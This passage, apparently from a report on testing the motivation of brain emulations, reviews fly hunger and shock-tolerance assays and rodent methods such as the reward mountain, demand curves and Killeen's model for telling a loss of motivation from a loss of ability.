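Hunger can also change how food tastes. According to the review *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*, a dopamine neuron called TH-VUM becomes more active the longer a fly starves, and its dopamine probably makes the sugar-sensing neurons respond more strongly. Silencing TH-VUM makes starved flies extend the proboscis to sugar less often, while making it more excitable increases this response, even in fed flies. Hunger also weakens flies' responses to bitter substances.

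It is less certain how much of this happens in the taste neurons themselves. *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* compared fed flies with flies starved for two days. The bitter-sensing neurons responded equally to the bitter chemical lobeline in both groups. The sugar-sensing neurons responded somewhat more to sucrose after starvation, but the difference was statistically reliable only for a strong solution and only by one of two measures.

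Fed flies reject the taste of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and hungry flies accept it. The acid activates both the sugar and the bitter pathways, and hunger increases the influence of the sugar pathway relative to the bitter one. Hunger changed the flies' behaviour much more than it changed their taste neurons, so *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* concludes that hunger probably acts further along these pathways. This is another reason not to simulate hunger in a model by making its sugar-sensing neurons more active.

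### Paying for sugar with a shock

Researchers often measure how much a fly wants food by making the food unpleasant. If a starved fly drinks bitter sugar water that a fed fly refuses, it may want the sugar more, or it may taste the bitterness less. Mishra and colleagues confirmed that flies avoided a bitter chemical less after 18 hours without food than after shorter fasts.

They therefore turned the FLIC's fault into a test. Their fly liquid-food electroshock assay, or FLEA, gives ten flies two wells of food, each with its own replaceable resistor. A smaller resistor lets more current through the fly. Flies do not seem to notice the current with a 33-megohm resistor, but the 10-megohm resistor in an ordinary FLIC deters them. The score compares the time they spend at each well:

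preference = (time at stronger current − time at weaker current) / total time at both wells

Flies that spend 10 seconds at the stronger current and 30 at the weaker one score (10 − 30)/40, or −0.5. Mishra and colleagues found a similar score when the wells held the same sugar but had different resistors (10 and 33 megohms).

The test is fair only if hunger doesn't change how sensitive flies are to the current. When the team analysed proboscis and leg contacts separately, avoidance did not change reliably with hunger for either. Hungrier flies had at first seemed to avoid the current more, but they also touch food more with the proboscis and less with the legs, and a proboscis contact carries about five times as much current.

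Better food could make up for the shock. With 10- and 33-megohm resistors, the flies became indifferent between the wells when the one with the stronger current held about four times as much sucrose. Hunger had a similar effect in another pairing:

| Weaker current (20 megohms) | Stronger current (4.7 megohms) | After 6 hours without food | After 18 hours without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mM sucrose | 100 mM sucrose | Prefer the weaker current | Prefer it about as much |
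| 10 mM sucrose | 100 mM sucrose | No clear preference | Prefer the stronger current |

The first row shows that the hungrier flies had not become numb to the shock. In the second, they accepted more shock for better food. This is good evidence of stronger motivation, but the FLEA controls only the shock. If hunger also sharpens the taste of sugar, the difference between 10 and 100 mM may simply taste larger to a hungrier fly. In an emulation, a tester could hold the sugar-sensing neurons at the firing rates of a fed fly and see whether hunger still changed the choice.

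The control with equal sugar helped Mishra and colleagues interpret their results on neuropeptide F, a signalling molecule that earlier work had linked to feeding motivation. Fly larvae with less of this signal eat less bitter food, so the team expected adult flies with silenced neuropeptide F neurons to give up sugar that came with a shock. Instead, the flies pursued it more. They also avoided the stronger current less when both wells held the same sugar, so they were apparently feeling or processing the shock less rather than wanting the sugar more. Flies with a faulty neuropeptide F receptor likewise made longer proboscis contacts at the noticeable current, but not at the unnoticeable one.

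When the team mixed bitter caffeine into the better food instead, flies with silenced neuropeptide F neurons avoided it more than usual. Silencing these neurons therefore made flies look less motivated in one test and more motivated in the other. An emulated fly should take both tests, each with a control in which the two foods are equal.

The shock test is hard to run on an emulation because nobody knows which sensory neurons detect the current, so a modeller would have to guess which ones to stimulate. Bitterness is easier, since researchers know which neurons sense it and can activate them with light in living flies. A tester could drive those neurons at the same rate in fed and hungry flies, and do the same in the emulation. This would bypass any effect of hunger on how the neurons detect a bitter chemical, but not its effects further along the pathway.

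### Crossing a shock zone to reach food

*A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which a fly must walk through shocks to reach food. A male fly starts at one end of a lane 12 centimetres long and 4 millimetres wide. Yeasty food lies at the other end, and the floor between them can deliver a one-second shock every two seconds. At 75 volts, about 70% of flies that had starved for 24 hours reached the food within five minutes, most of them in the first half of the test. Few fed flies reached it, and most starved flies stayed back when there was no food to smell.

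This pattern rules out restlessness and general numbness to shock as explanations. Starved flies do move about more, as the review *Internal State Dependent Odor Processing and Perception* notes, but either effect would have made them cross the shocks without food too. A keener sense of smell is harder to rule out, because *The CCHamide 1 receptor modulates sensory perception and olfactory behavior in starved Drosophila* reports that starvation strengthened responses to every odour tested, including a repellent one. Tests of odour tracking, which measure how long a hungry fly keeps walking towards a food smell that never leads to food, have the same weakness.

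Bodas and colleagues traced the decision to three sets of neurons. The first set releases the neuropeptide leucokinin, and some of its neurons become more active during starvation. Leucokinin makes the second set, PV5K1, respond more strongly to the smell of food. PV5K1 neurons then reduce the activity of the third set, FB2B, which respond to shock and make the fly avoid it.

Silencing and activating the neurons gave results that fit this account. Flies with silenced FB2B neurons went further into the shocks, whether or not they were hungry or could smell food. Starved flies with silenced leucokinin neurons held back. Activating either the leucokinin or the PV5K1 neurons made more fed flies go towards the food, but only when they could smell food. Without food odour, FB2B neurons responded to shocks about equally in fed and starved flies. They responded much less in starved flies that could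 smell food.

The team interprets this as hunger overriding avoidance without dulling the shock. But a central response to the shock shrank when hungry flies smelled food. The effect could therefore also be described as pain relief that hungry flies get only when food is near, and behaviour alone would not distinguish the two interpretations.

The controls for movement and sensation are fairly good. None of the manipulations changed how fast flies walked in the same lane, but the team measured this with the shocks off, so a manipulation could still have changed how well flies walked while being shocked. Silencing the leucokinin or PV5K1 neurons did not change ordinary shock avoidance. Flies with silenced leucokinin neurons could still find food in an arena without shocks. Flies with silenced PV5K1 neurons were worse at this, so part of their reluctance to cross may come from trouble following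 the smell.

Bodas and colleagues excluded flies that stayed motionless in the entry zone throughout. This makes sense if the flies were sick, but it would also exclude a healthy fly that refused to move. Applying the same rule to emulations could discard the failure the test should detect. A motionless emulation needs a walking test without shocks before anyone interprets its stillness.

The experiment suggests a demanding test for an emulated fly, which should cross only when it is hungry and smells food. The male fly connectome shows direct connections from the likely PV5K1 neurons to FB2B, but not how strongly leucokinin changes the PV5K1 response. In a model with the wiring but no leucokinin, food odour would presumably have the same effect on a fed fly as on a starved one.

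Hungry flies tolerate only some shocks to reach a reward. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, starved flies learned that an odour predicted sugar, then had to choose between that odour with 90-volt shocks and another odour without shocks. The longer the test lasted, the more they avoided the sugar odour. The voltage, the timing of the shocks and the reward all differed from the lane experiment, so the living flies and the copy need to take exactly the same version of the test.

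### Alcohol cues and memories that depend on hunger

The fly's nearest equivalent of conditioned place preference uses odours instead of rooms. Kaun and colleagues (2011), in *A Drosophila model for alcohol reward*, exposed flies to two neutral odours and paired one with enough ethanol vapour to make the flies moderately drunk. Later the flies climbed a Y-shaped maze with one odour in each arm and no ethanol in either. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* reports that the flies avoided the ethanol odour 30 minutes after training. A preference for it first appeared at 12 hours and was present at 24, when flies would cross an electric shock to reach it.

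The result can therefore reverse depending on when the fly is tested. An emulated fly tested half an hour after training should avoid the odour, and one that already preferred it would not match a real fly. The dose matters too. *Drosophila melanogaster as a model to study drug addiction* reports that only moderate doses, which make flies hyperactive, produce the preference. Nunez, Azanchi and Kaun (2018), in *Cue-Induced Ethanol Seeking in Drosophila melanogaster Is Dose-Dependent*, add that the number, length and spacing of the exposures affect it.

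When Kaun and colleagues temporarily blocked the output of dopamine neurons, flies could still form the preference but could not show it. The dopamine-deficient mice behaved similarly with the morphine room. *Hunger Recruits a Parallel Circuit Encoding Alcohol Reward* reports that silencing neurons that make octopamine and the related chemical tyramine weakened the preference in food-deprived flies but not in fed ones. An emulation without working octopamine might therefore fail the test only when hungry.

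Hunger also controls whether flies use what they have learned about food, as *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly* explains. In a fed fly, a few dopamine neurons suppress the output of the mushroom body, so the fly does not follow an odour it has learned to associate with food. Hunger activates neuropeptide F neurons, which inhibit those dopamine neurons and let the memory guide behaviour. A fed copy that ignores the odour may still remember it, so the tester should make the copy hungry before concluding that the scan lost the memory.

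### Working for sugar

Researchers have for decades trained flies to avoid heat and other punishments through their own actions, but tasks in which flies work for food came later. Wiggin and colleagues (2021), in *Rest Is Required to Learn an Appetitively-Reinforced Operant Task in Drosophila*, built the first such task with a sugar reward. A hungry fly walks round a track with three arms. Each time it passes the centre it turns left or right, and a turn in the rewarded direction gives it ten seconds with dried sugar at the end of the arm. The rewarded arm depends on which arm the fly is coming from, so the fly has to learn a turn direction rather than a location.

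In the first large group of 172 flies, 11 rested for at least three minutes early in training, and on average these came to favour the rewarded turn. The 139 that did not rest showed no improvement. (The team excluded flies that later rested a lot.) Even the resting flies made only about two or three more correct turns in every 20. The effect appeared again in later groups, so it probably did not arise by chance from the way the first group was divided. Flies that received the same sequence of rewards regardless of their own turns did not learn, even if they rested. Forcing flies to sleep did not help either.

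More than nine out of ten living flies fail this task, so a copy's failure would be almost uninformative. Success would be more interesting, but the copy would probably need spontaneous rest, which is an odd requirement for a test of motivation, as well as plasticity and hunger.

Another task measures choice and requires little effort. Flies choosing between two odours that are each sometimes rewarded divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. If one odour has supplied three quarters of the rewards, the fly picks it about three quarters of the time. This matching depends on synapses in the mushroom body that adjust according to both the reward the fly expects and the reward it gets. The learning rule that Asis added to his whole-brain model has no term for expected reward, so the model might learn to avoid an odour but still fail to match its choices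 to past rewards.

Nobody appears to have run a true progressive-ratio schedule on flies. The three-armed track rewards every correct turn, and a natural next step would be to require two turns, then four, then eight, if enough flies could learn the first stage. Fullness would soon interfere, since a fly needs only about two seconds to take a sugar meal. A tester could instead raise the current at one well of a FLEA in steps until a single fly stopped drinking. That would give something like a breakpoint, but it would measure the fly's tolerance of shock, not how much work it would do.

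### Dopamine neurons that attract in one test and repel in another

If certain dopamine neurons signalled reward in every situation, a tester might be able to infer an emulated fly's "wanting" from their activity. Rohrsen, Kumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Pain is so close to pleasure*, looked for such neurons. They used 52 fly lines, most with a light-sensitive channel in a different set of dopamine neurons. The flies were blind, so light affected them mainly by activating those neurons. Flies should have sought the light if they found the activation rewarding and avoided it if they found it unpleasant.

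The flies could do this in four set-ups. In the first two, groups of flies chose between a lit and a dark arm of a T-maze, with red light in one set-up and yellow in the other. In the third, single flies explored a Y-maze in which one arm lit up when they entered. In the fourth, a tethered fly pushed a small platform left or right with its legs, like a joystick, to turn the light on or off.

Only 13 lines were tested in all four assays, and three showed the same direction of preference in each. Chance would produce one or two, because a line with random results has a one-in-eight chance of four matching signs. The team retested the two lines with the strongest effects. In the yellow T-maze, neither showed any preference, even with about 1,000 flies per group. With the joystick, the line that had seemed to like the light now avoided it. The other avoided the light at first but gradually developed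 a slight preference for it during the session.

The screen has weaknesses that make its negative result less conclusive. The flies had eaten, whereas earlier studies found rewarding effects of dopamine neurons in hungry or thirsty flies. Rohrsen and colleagues had also adjusted the light using neurons that sense heat or bitterness, which may need different stimulation from dopamine neurons. Three of the four set-ups tested too few flies to detect weak effects reliably. Movement could also distort the scores, because flies that slowed down in the lit arm of the Y-maze tended to spend more time there. Flies can seek activation of some neurons. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which flies preferred a place where light activated their neuropeptide F neurons.

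Even so, the results make a single "wanting" score for a fly hard to defend. A modeller cannot measure a simulated fly's motivation by adding up the firing of its dopamine neurons, because the same neurons may attract the fly in one situation and repel it in another. A tester also cannot assume that results from one set-up predict results in another. The screen compared artificial activation in different flies, not the keenness of one fly across several tests, so it does not show that ordinary food seeking varies as much. Whether it does depends on how stable individual differences among flies are. Many of the fly tests also score groups, ten at a time in the FLEA, so they describe a strain better than an individual. For now, the better measure is a motivational profile, which is one animal's pattern of results across several tests.

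### How far wanting and liking separate in flies

Flies have rough counterparts of the tests that separate wanting from liking in rats. How much shock a fly will accept to get food resembles a measure of wanting. Proboscis extension and the length of its visits to sweet food are closer to measures of liking, although neither shows that the fly enjoys anything.

Experiments on flies have separated responses to different foods and to different properties of sugar, but not quite wanting from liking. When Weaver and colleagues silenced one part of the mushroom body, fed flies no longer made longer visits to sweeter sugar, while their interest in yeast stayed the same. Starvation brought the longer visits back, so hungry flies seem to have another route to the same behaviour. *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* reports that blocking octopamine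 neurons impaired short-term memory for an odour paired with a sweet sugar that has no food value, but left long-term memory for nutritious sucrose intact. This separates sweetness from food value, but a fly could want or like a sugar for either reason.

The leucokinin experiment comes closer. Silencing leucokinin neurons made starved flies less willing to cross shocks to reach food, yet they still found food normally when there were no shocks. But both tests measure food seeking, which is a form of wanting.

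Dopamine is also a poor guide, because it does not separate seeking sugar from reacting to it as neatly in flies as it does in rats. The TH-VUM experiments suggest that a starved fly emulation that lost its dopamine should both seek sugar less and react to it less. If its reaction stayed normal, as a dopamine-depleted rat's does, that would be evidence against the emulation's accuracy.

A more direct experiment would silence the leucokinin neurons in starved flies, then film the same flies drinking sugar without shocks and crossing shocks to reach food. If they crossed less but drank for as long as before, the result would be close to that from dopamine-depleted rats and would provide a clear pattern for an emulated fly to match.

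## Telling a loss of motivation from a loss of ability

Many laboratory scores for motivation fall when a reward loses its value, but also when the animal loses strength or speed. Researchers who study drugs and brain damage deal with this by varying the strength of the reward, the work required to earn it, or both, and plotting performance at each setting. A change in value can then affect the curve differently from a change in ability. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on a brain emulation, so we can only infer what they would show about one.

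### Shifting the curve

In much of this work, rats press a lever to earn a short burst of electrical pulses to the brain. The pulses come from an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the lateral hypothalamus. More pulses per second make the reward stronger, up to a limit.

Early experimenters compared how fast rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation with and without a drug. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* explains why this can mislead. Rats have a top speed, and they stop pressing if the stimulation is too weak. The same drug can therefore seem to have a large effect when the stimulation is moderate and no effect when it is strong. Pressing rates also change for reasons unrelated to reward.

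The curve-shift method, which Edmonds and Gallistel introduced in 1974, measures performance across a range of stimulation strengths. In one version, described in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, rats worked for stimulation at 15 frequencies, from 141 pulses per second down to 28. At each frequency, they got a few free bursts and then had 50 seconds to press for more. They went through the series five times.

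Suppose a rat presses at most 80 times a minute and reaches half that rate at 60 pulses per second. If a drug weakens the reward, the rat should need more pulses per second to press as fast, so the curve of pressing rate against pulse frequency moves to the right. The rat might reach half its maximum at 90 pulses per second, but its maximum would still be 80 presses a minute. If the drug makes the rat clumsy, the maximum might drop to 50, but the rat should still reach half of that new maximum at about 60 pulses per second. On this reasoning, a sideways shift indicates a change in reward, and a lower maximum indicates a change in ability.

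However, the rule is not reliable. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit of Rewards?* (Hernandez, Breton and colleagues, 2010) points out that changing the effort or time a response takes can also move the curve sideways. A rat stops pressing a lever when the stimulation is too weak to be worth more to it than resting or grooming, and if the lever is heavier, it stops at a higher stimulation strength. An emulation with weak simulated muscles might therefore need stronger stimulation to start pressing, even if its reward circuits worked perfectly.

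### The reward mountain

Arvanitogiannis and Shizgal reduced this ambiguity in 2008 by varying how much work the reward required as well as its strength. In the version described in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013), the total time the rat must hold the lever down to earn a burst is called the price. The experimenters measure time allocation, the share of the available time that the rat spends working. Time allocation plotted against pulse frequency and price forms a surface called the reward mountain, which slopes down from its high region as the reward gets weaker or the price rises.

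The model has two steps. The first converts pulse frequency, F, into reward intensity, R, on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = F^g / (F^g + F_hm^g)

F_hm is the frequency that produces half the maximum intensity, and g sets how steeply intensity rises. The second step converts intensity and price, P, into time allocation, TA:

TA = TA_min + (TA_max − TA_min) × R^s / (R^s + (P/P_e)^s)

TA_min and TA_max are the least and most time the rat spends working, and s sets how sharply the rat responds to changes in payoff. P_e is the price at which time allocation for the strongest possible reward is halfway between TA_min and TA_max. For a weaker reward, the halfway price is P_e × R. If P_e is 10 seconds, the halfway price for a reward half as intense as the strongest is 5 seconds.

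An example shows why the second variable helps. Suppose a rat has an F_hm of 50 pulses per second, a P_e of 10 seconds and a g of 2. At a price of 5 seconds, its time allocation is halfway when the stimulation is 50 pulses per second. One drug doubles P_e to 20 seconds, while another lowers F_hm to 29 pulses per second and leaves P_e unchanged. At the same price, both drugs move the halfway point to 29 pulses per second, so a curve-shift experiment could not tell them apart. But if the experimenter offers the strongest stimulation and raises the price, the halfway price is 20 seconds with the first drug and 10 seconds with the second.

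A shift along the frequency axis means sensitivity has changed, so the rat needs more or fewer pulses to get the same reward intensity. The cause must lie in the stages that turn the stimulation into reward intensity. For example, fewer neurons may respond to the electrode, or their synapses may be weaker. A shift along the price axis means the rat will do more or less work for a reward. The gain of the reward circuits may have changed, which multiplies the intensity of every reward by the same factor. But the work may also feel harder or easier, or other activities may have become more or less attractive.

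Hernandez and colleagues used the method to test an old belief that cocaine makes the brain's reward circuits more sensitive. During cocaine infusions, all seven rats were willing to work two to four times as much for the reward. The shift along the frequency axis was much smaller. The rats needed about 17% fewer pulses on average, and the change was not statistically reliable in three of them. A change in how much the rats would work probably also explains most of the sideways movement in earlier researchers' curves, which they had interpreted as greater sensitivity because their experiments did not measure willingness to work separately.

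### What the mountain cannot separate

The mountain can't be used to distinguish lower gain from greater felt effort. In the model, a rat compares the payoff from working with the payoff from resting, grooming or exploring. Halving the intensity of every reward or doubling the felt effort halves the payoff from working, and so halves P_e. Hernandez and colleagues therefore could not say whether cocaine had increased the reward or made holding the lever feel easier. They thought it unlikely that the drug had worked only by making other activities less attractive, because P_e rose so much.

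Like the barrier maze, this method can't distinguish a weak emulation from an unwilling one, because both make the same choices. It handles slowness better than the maze does, because the task is to hold down a lever for a length of time, and an emulation with a slow paw needs almost the same time as a quick one. The lever must be light enough for a weak emulation to hold down.

The two axes are not perfectly separate even in healthy rats. Breton and colleagues compared quarter-second bursts with one-second bursts. Reward builds up during a burst, so a shorter burst needs more pulses per second to reach the same intensity. The mountain should therefore move along the frequency axis but not the price axis. It moved along the frequency axis in all six rats, but in three of them it also moved along the price axis. Breton and colleagues suspect that the electrodes in those three activated two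 parallel reward circuits. A small price shift in an emulation therefore doesn't prove that gain or effort has changed.

Very short work times per reward are also uninformative. Breton and colleagues used earlier measurements suggesting that rats barely notice differences between required work times below about 2 seconds, while from about 4 seconds how demanding the work feels closely follows the actual time required. A copy could match its original at 1 second because both treat so short a time as almost no work.

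### Rewarding a copy by stimulating its neurons

A tester can reward a copy by making selected neurons in the model fire, which bypasses the tongue and gut. If the copy works as hard for this stimulation as the original animal did but won't work for sugar, the fault probably lies between the mouth and the stimulated neurons. If it works for neither, the tester should look at later stages, including memory and movement.

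Matching the stimulation is hard. In a living rat, the electrode excites whatever suitable fibres pass near its tip. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* describes the brain as adding up the resulting spikes, so a few fibres firing fast are as rewarding as many firing slowly if they produce the same total number of spikes over the same time. The copy would therefore need roughly the right number of spikes in the right fibres, but experimenters have not fully identified which fibres carry the reward signal. Hernandez and colleagues think their electrodes excited few dopamine fibres directly, because these fibres are thin and hard to stimulate.

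Light stimulates neurons more selectively. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path*, rats worked for light that activated their dopamine neurons. GBR-12909, the drug that slows the removal of dopamine, shifted the mountain along both axes in all seven rats, though one rat's frequency shift was small and in the opposite direction to the others. An emulation with working dopamine release and removal should reproduce the usual pattern. This would be a more demanding test than matching the original's mountain without a drug.

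The strength of the stimulation also matters. *Brain stimulation reward supports discriminability and stable responding in progressive ratio tasks* set the reward at 95%, 50% or 25% of the frequency that had produced each rat's maximum response rate. The rats earned about as many rewards at 50% as at 95%, but fewer at 25%. A copy with half the normal sensitivity could therefore get a normal score if the tester used only strong stimulation.

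An emulation might also help separate gain from effort. Hernandez and colleagues note that if researchers could find the circuit that computes reward intensity, they could measure its gain from its output. That output is difficult to record in a living rat. In an emulation, a tester can read the activity of every neuron, but still has to work out which neurons to read.

### Demand curves for food

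For food, researchers more often borrow the demand curve from economics. The price is the number of presses per pellet, and the curve shows how many pellets an animal earns at each price. Minnaard, Luijendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats*, gave rats eight minutes at each of five prices, from 5 to 80 presses per sugar pellet. They fitted the results with a widely used equation:

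log Q = log Q0 + k(e^(−α × Q0 × C) − 1)

Q is the number of pellets earned and C is the price. Q0 is the number the animal would take if pellets took almost no effort to earn, so it measures appetite. The constant k sets how far consumption can fall, in powers of ten if the logarithms are base 10. The main measure of motivation is α, which sets how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. A higher α means the animal gives up the food more readily or, in economists' terms, that the food has less "essential value" to it.

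Suppose a rat has a Q0 of 60 pellets, an α of 0.0001 and a k of 2. It earns about 52 pellets when each takes 5 presses and 18 when each takes 50. If α doubles, it still earns 46 at 5 presses but only 7 or 8 at 50. A loss of essential value therefore reduces intake mostly when each pellet takes many presses. If appetite falls instead, the rat takes fewer pellets even when they require almost no pressing.

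Slow movement can make an animal seem to value food less, though. A rat that presses 20 times a minute can make 160 presses in eight minutes, enough for two pellets at the highest price. The slow copy from the breakpoint example, at 11 presses a minute, can make only 88, enough for one. Suppose the copy earns 55% as many pellets as the rat at every price. Its Q0 drops from 60 to 33. Because the equation multiplies α by Q0, α has to rise by a factor of 1.8 to keep the curve the same shape. The higher α makes the copy seem to value food much less than the rat does, even though it is only slower. Sessions long enough for both animals to take all the food they want would avoid this error, but a copy without a gut might then never stop eating.

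The experiment by Minnaard and colleagues shows that a demand curve and a breakpoint can give opposite results. The team used a drug to activate specially modified dopamine neurons in the rats' midbrain. They expected the rats to keep working as each pellet required more presses, but α rose and the rats earned fewer pellets, as if sugar had lost value. Yet the same treatment raised their breakpoints on a progressive-ratio schedule. The rats also earned fewer pellets when the requirement stayed at 60 presses throughout, so trouble adjusting to new requirements does not explain the fall.

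The treatment also made the rats move around more, which may help explain the conflicting results. A restless rat could waste much of an eight-minute block moving around. The progressive-ratio session, however, ended only after 30 minutes without a reward, so a rat that kept returning to the lever could still reach a high breakpoint. Whatever the cause, an emulation with overactive dopamine neurons might seem to want sugar less on one test and more on the other.

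Another problem is that α depends on the choice of k. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* (Newman and Ferrario, 2020) fitted the same cocaine intake data from one rat with four values of k between 3 and 6. In the form of the equation given above, α ranged from 0.0047 to 0.0149. Laboratories often choose k from the range of their data, so two teams could report very different values of α for the same animal. A tester comparing a copy with its original should at least use the same k for both.

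Newman and Ferrario recommend measures that depend less on this choice, such as the price at which the animal does the most work, multiplied by Q0. In their example, this product varied by only 16% across the four fits. They also propose an equation in which consumption falls to zero at very high prices, as it must in a real animal. The older equation, in which consumption never quite reaches zero, is still in use. *Reducing astrocyte calcium in the nucleus accumbens core increases reward valuation* applies it to rats working for 11 doses of cocaine.

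### Killeen's model of pressing and pausing

The psychologist Peter Killeen took a different approach by modelling how fast an animal presses during a session. In his theory, each reward makes an animal active for a while, and its body limits how fast it can turn that activity into presses. In 2012 he and Christopher Bradshaw published a version for progressive-ratio schedules. It predicts the running rate, which leaves out pauses:

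running rate = 1 / [δ × (1 + T/a)]

T is the time between the previous two rewards. The response time, δ, is the shortest time in which the animal can make one press. The activation, a, is how many seconds of activity one reward produces, and researchers use it to measure the reward's value. When T is small, the animal presses near its top speed. As more presses are required for each reward, rewards come further apart and pressing slows, especially if a is low. A separate equation predicts that pauses lengthen as the time between rewards grows.

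*Effects of SKF-83566 and haloperidol on performance on progressive ratio schedules* (Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues, 2013) used the model to examine how two dopamine blockers reduce work for food. Rats given 0.05 or 0.1 mg/kg of haloperidol worked for sugar solution or corn oil. Haloperidol lowered *a* for both foods but did not change δ or the pauses. SKF-83566, which blocks a different family of dopamine receptors, lowered *a* for sugar but not for corn oil. By this analysis, the drugs reduced the value of the reward without slowing the rats' movements.

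That conclusion may go too far, because rats on haloperidol in the effort-based choice tests did less work for a better food but still preferred it when it was free. A lower *a* may therefore reflect less willingness to work rather than a less valuable reward. The model separates both explanations from slow pressing but, like the reward mountain, does not separate them from each other.

The model can also detect changes that a breakpoint misses. When Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues gave rats 1 mg/kg of THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, the value of *a* for sugar rose from 23 to 31 seconds, but breakpoints did not change reliably. The effect may have started on the tongue, because taste buds have receptors for THC and activating them makes sweet things taste sweeter, so an emulation with a simplified tongue might not show it.

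δ doesn't depend only on physical ability either, since larger rewards lengthened it in the rats that Rickard and colleagues tested. It also includes short breaks between bursts of pressing, because the model has no separate term for them.

### Two copies with half the breakpoint

Suppose a rat has an activation, a, of 24 seconds and a response time, δ, of 0.2 seconds, close to the averages Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues found for sugar. Two faulty copies of the rat each reach half its breakpoint. The first copy values the reward half as much, so its a is 12 seconds. The second values the reward normally but moves at half speed, so its δ is 0.4 seconds.

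If pauses are left out and each reward takes as long to earn as the last, the time needed to complete N presses is

T = N × δ / (1 − N × δ/a)

This time grows without limit as N approaches a/δ, which sets the highest requirement the animal can sustain. For the rat, a/δ is 24/0.2, or 120 presses. For the first copy it is 12/0.2 and for the second 24/0.4, so both stop at 60. (On a real progressive-ratio schedule, each reward takes longer to earn than the last, and pauses and stopping rules matter too, so actual breakpoints would differ.)

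The table shows the model's predictions for other measurements. The last row uses the reward mountain and assumes that the first copy's fault also halves the payoff from brain stimulation.

| Measurement | Original rat | Copy with lower reward value | Copy with slower movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sustainable requirement | 120 presses | 60 presses | 60 presses |
| Time per press when rewards come 6 seconds apart | 0.25 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.50 seconds |
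| Time per press when rewards come 60 seconds apart | 0.70 seconds | 1.20 seconds | 1.40 seconds |
| Halfway price for the strongest brain stimulation | 10 seconds of holding | 5 seconds of holding | 10 seconds of holding |

As in the earlier breakpoint example, the two copies differ most clearly early in the session, when only the slow copy presses much more slowly than the rat. Once rewards are a minute apart, the copies press at similar speeds, and noisy data could easily hide the difference. A tester who looked only at the last few requirements before the breakpoint might not tell them apart.

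Plotting the time per press against the time between rewards makes the comparison easier. The model predicts a straight line that starts at δ and rises with a slope of δ/a. The two copies have the same slope, which is why they have the same breakpoint, but their lines start at 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The holding test is an independent check, because a slow paw is almost no disadvantage once the copy has pushed the lever down.

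Doubling the reward, a, would bring either copy back to 120 presses, so a recovery would show only that both respond to reward and would not distinguish them.

Even without data from the original rat, the slow copy would be easier to spot than the copy that values the reward less. In the sugar experiment, δ averaged 0.21 seconds with a standard deviation between rats of about 0.07, so the slow copy's 0.4 seconds would be unusual. Activation, a, averaged 23 seconds with a standard deviation of about 19, so the other copy's 12 seconds would be ordinary. To detect that copy's loss of motivation, the tester would have to measure a in the original rat before scanning it.

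### When slowness is itself motivational

The two-copies example assumes that slow movement is a fault of ability. Some researchers reject that assumption. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, argue that how fast an animal acts is a decision based on costs and benefits. Acting quickly takes more effort, but acting slowly delays every later reward. If an action takes τ seconds, its cost is roughly

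cost = c/τ + r × τ

If an animal takes time τ to act, the effort of hurrying is c/τ, where c is how hard it is for the animal to act quickly. The reward it could have earned in that time is rτ, where r is its average rate of reward. The sum of the two is lowest when τ = √(c/r), so if r becomes four times as high, the animal should act twice as fast.

This explains why hungry rats do everything faster, including things that bring no food. Food is worth more to them, so r is higher and they give up more by spending time grooming. Niv and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine, rather than its brief bursts, signals r. A copy with too little background dopamine would then press slowly even with a perfect body. A tester who fitted Killeen's model to its presses could get a longer δ and mistake a motivational fault for a physical one.

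The best-known human case is Parkinson's disease, in which people lose dopamine neurons and move slowly. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) describes a 2007 experiment in which Mazzoni and colleagues asked seven patients to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but needed more attempts to complete the required number of fast movements. They needed the most attempts when the movement took the most energy. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the patients were able to move fast but were unconsciously reluctant to use the energy.

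Threats can make people with Parkinson's move faster, which fits this view. In *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed*, they sped up by 8–9% when they might get a mild electric shock. But healthy people sped up by 13–15%, so the threat did not close the gap between the two groups.

Herz and Brown doubt that patients move slowly to save energy. Very slow movements use more energy than normal ones, and patients use more energy to walk than healthy people do. Patients are also slow to relax their grip, which wastes effort. Herz and Brown think patients are slow partly because they have difficulty switching between holding still and moving. They add that the patients in the 2007 experiment were on medication and that speed varies from one attempt to the next, so anyone who tries often enough will sometimes move fast. Unmedicated patients with severe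 symptoms might never reach the required speed.

Another experiment suggests that motivation and movement can be measured separately even when dopamine affects both. Le Bouc and colleagues had patients with Parkinson's disease squeeze a grip for money, with and without their medication. Without it, patients built up force more slowly, whatever the reward, and this slowness correlated with the severity of their movement symptoms. They also increased their force less when more money was at stake, which correlated with their apathy. After deep brain stimulation, some patients move much better but lose interest in their hobbies, which also suggests that the two problems are partly separate.

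The role that Niv and colleagues give to dopamine is also in dispute. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested it in healthy people with two tasks in which they chose how much effort to make. Changing dopamine affected how vigorously people responded, but not through how much reward they would lose by being slow. Slowness caused by a change in dopamine could still be motivational, for instance if dopamine alters how demanding an action feels.

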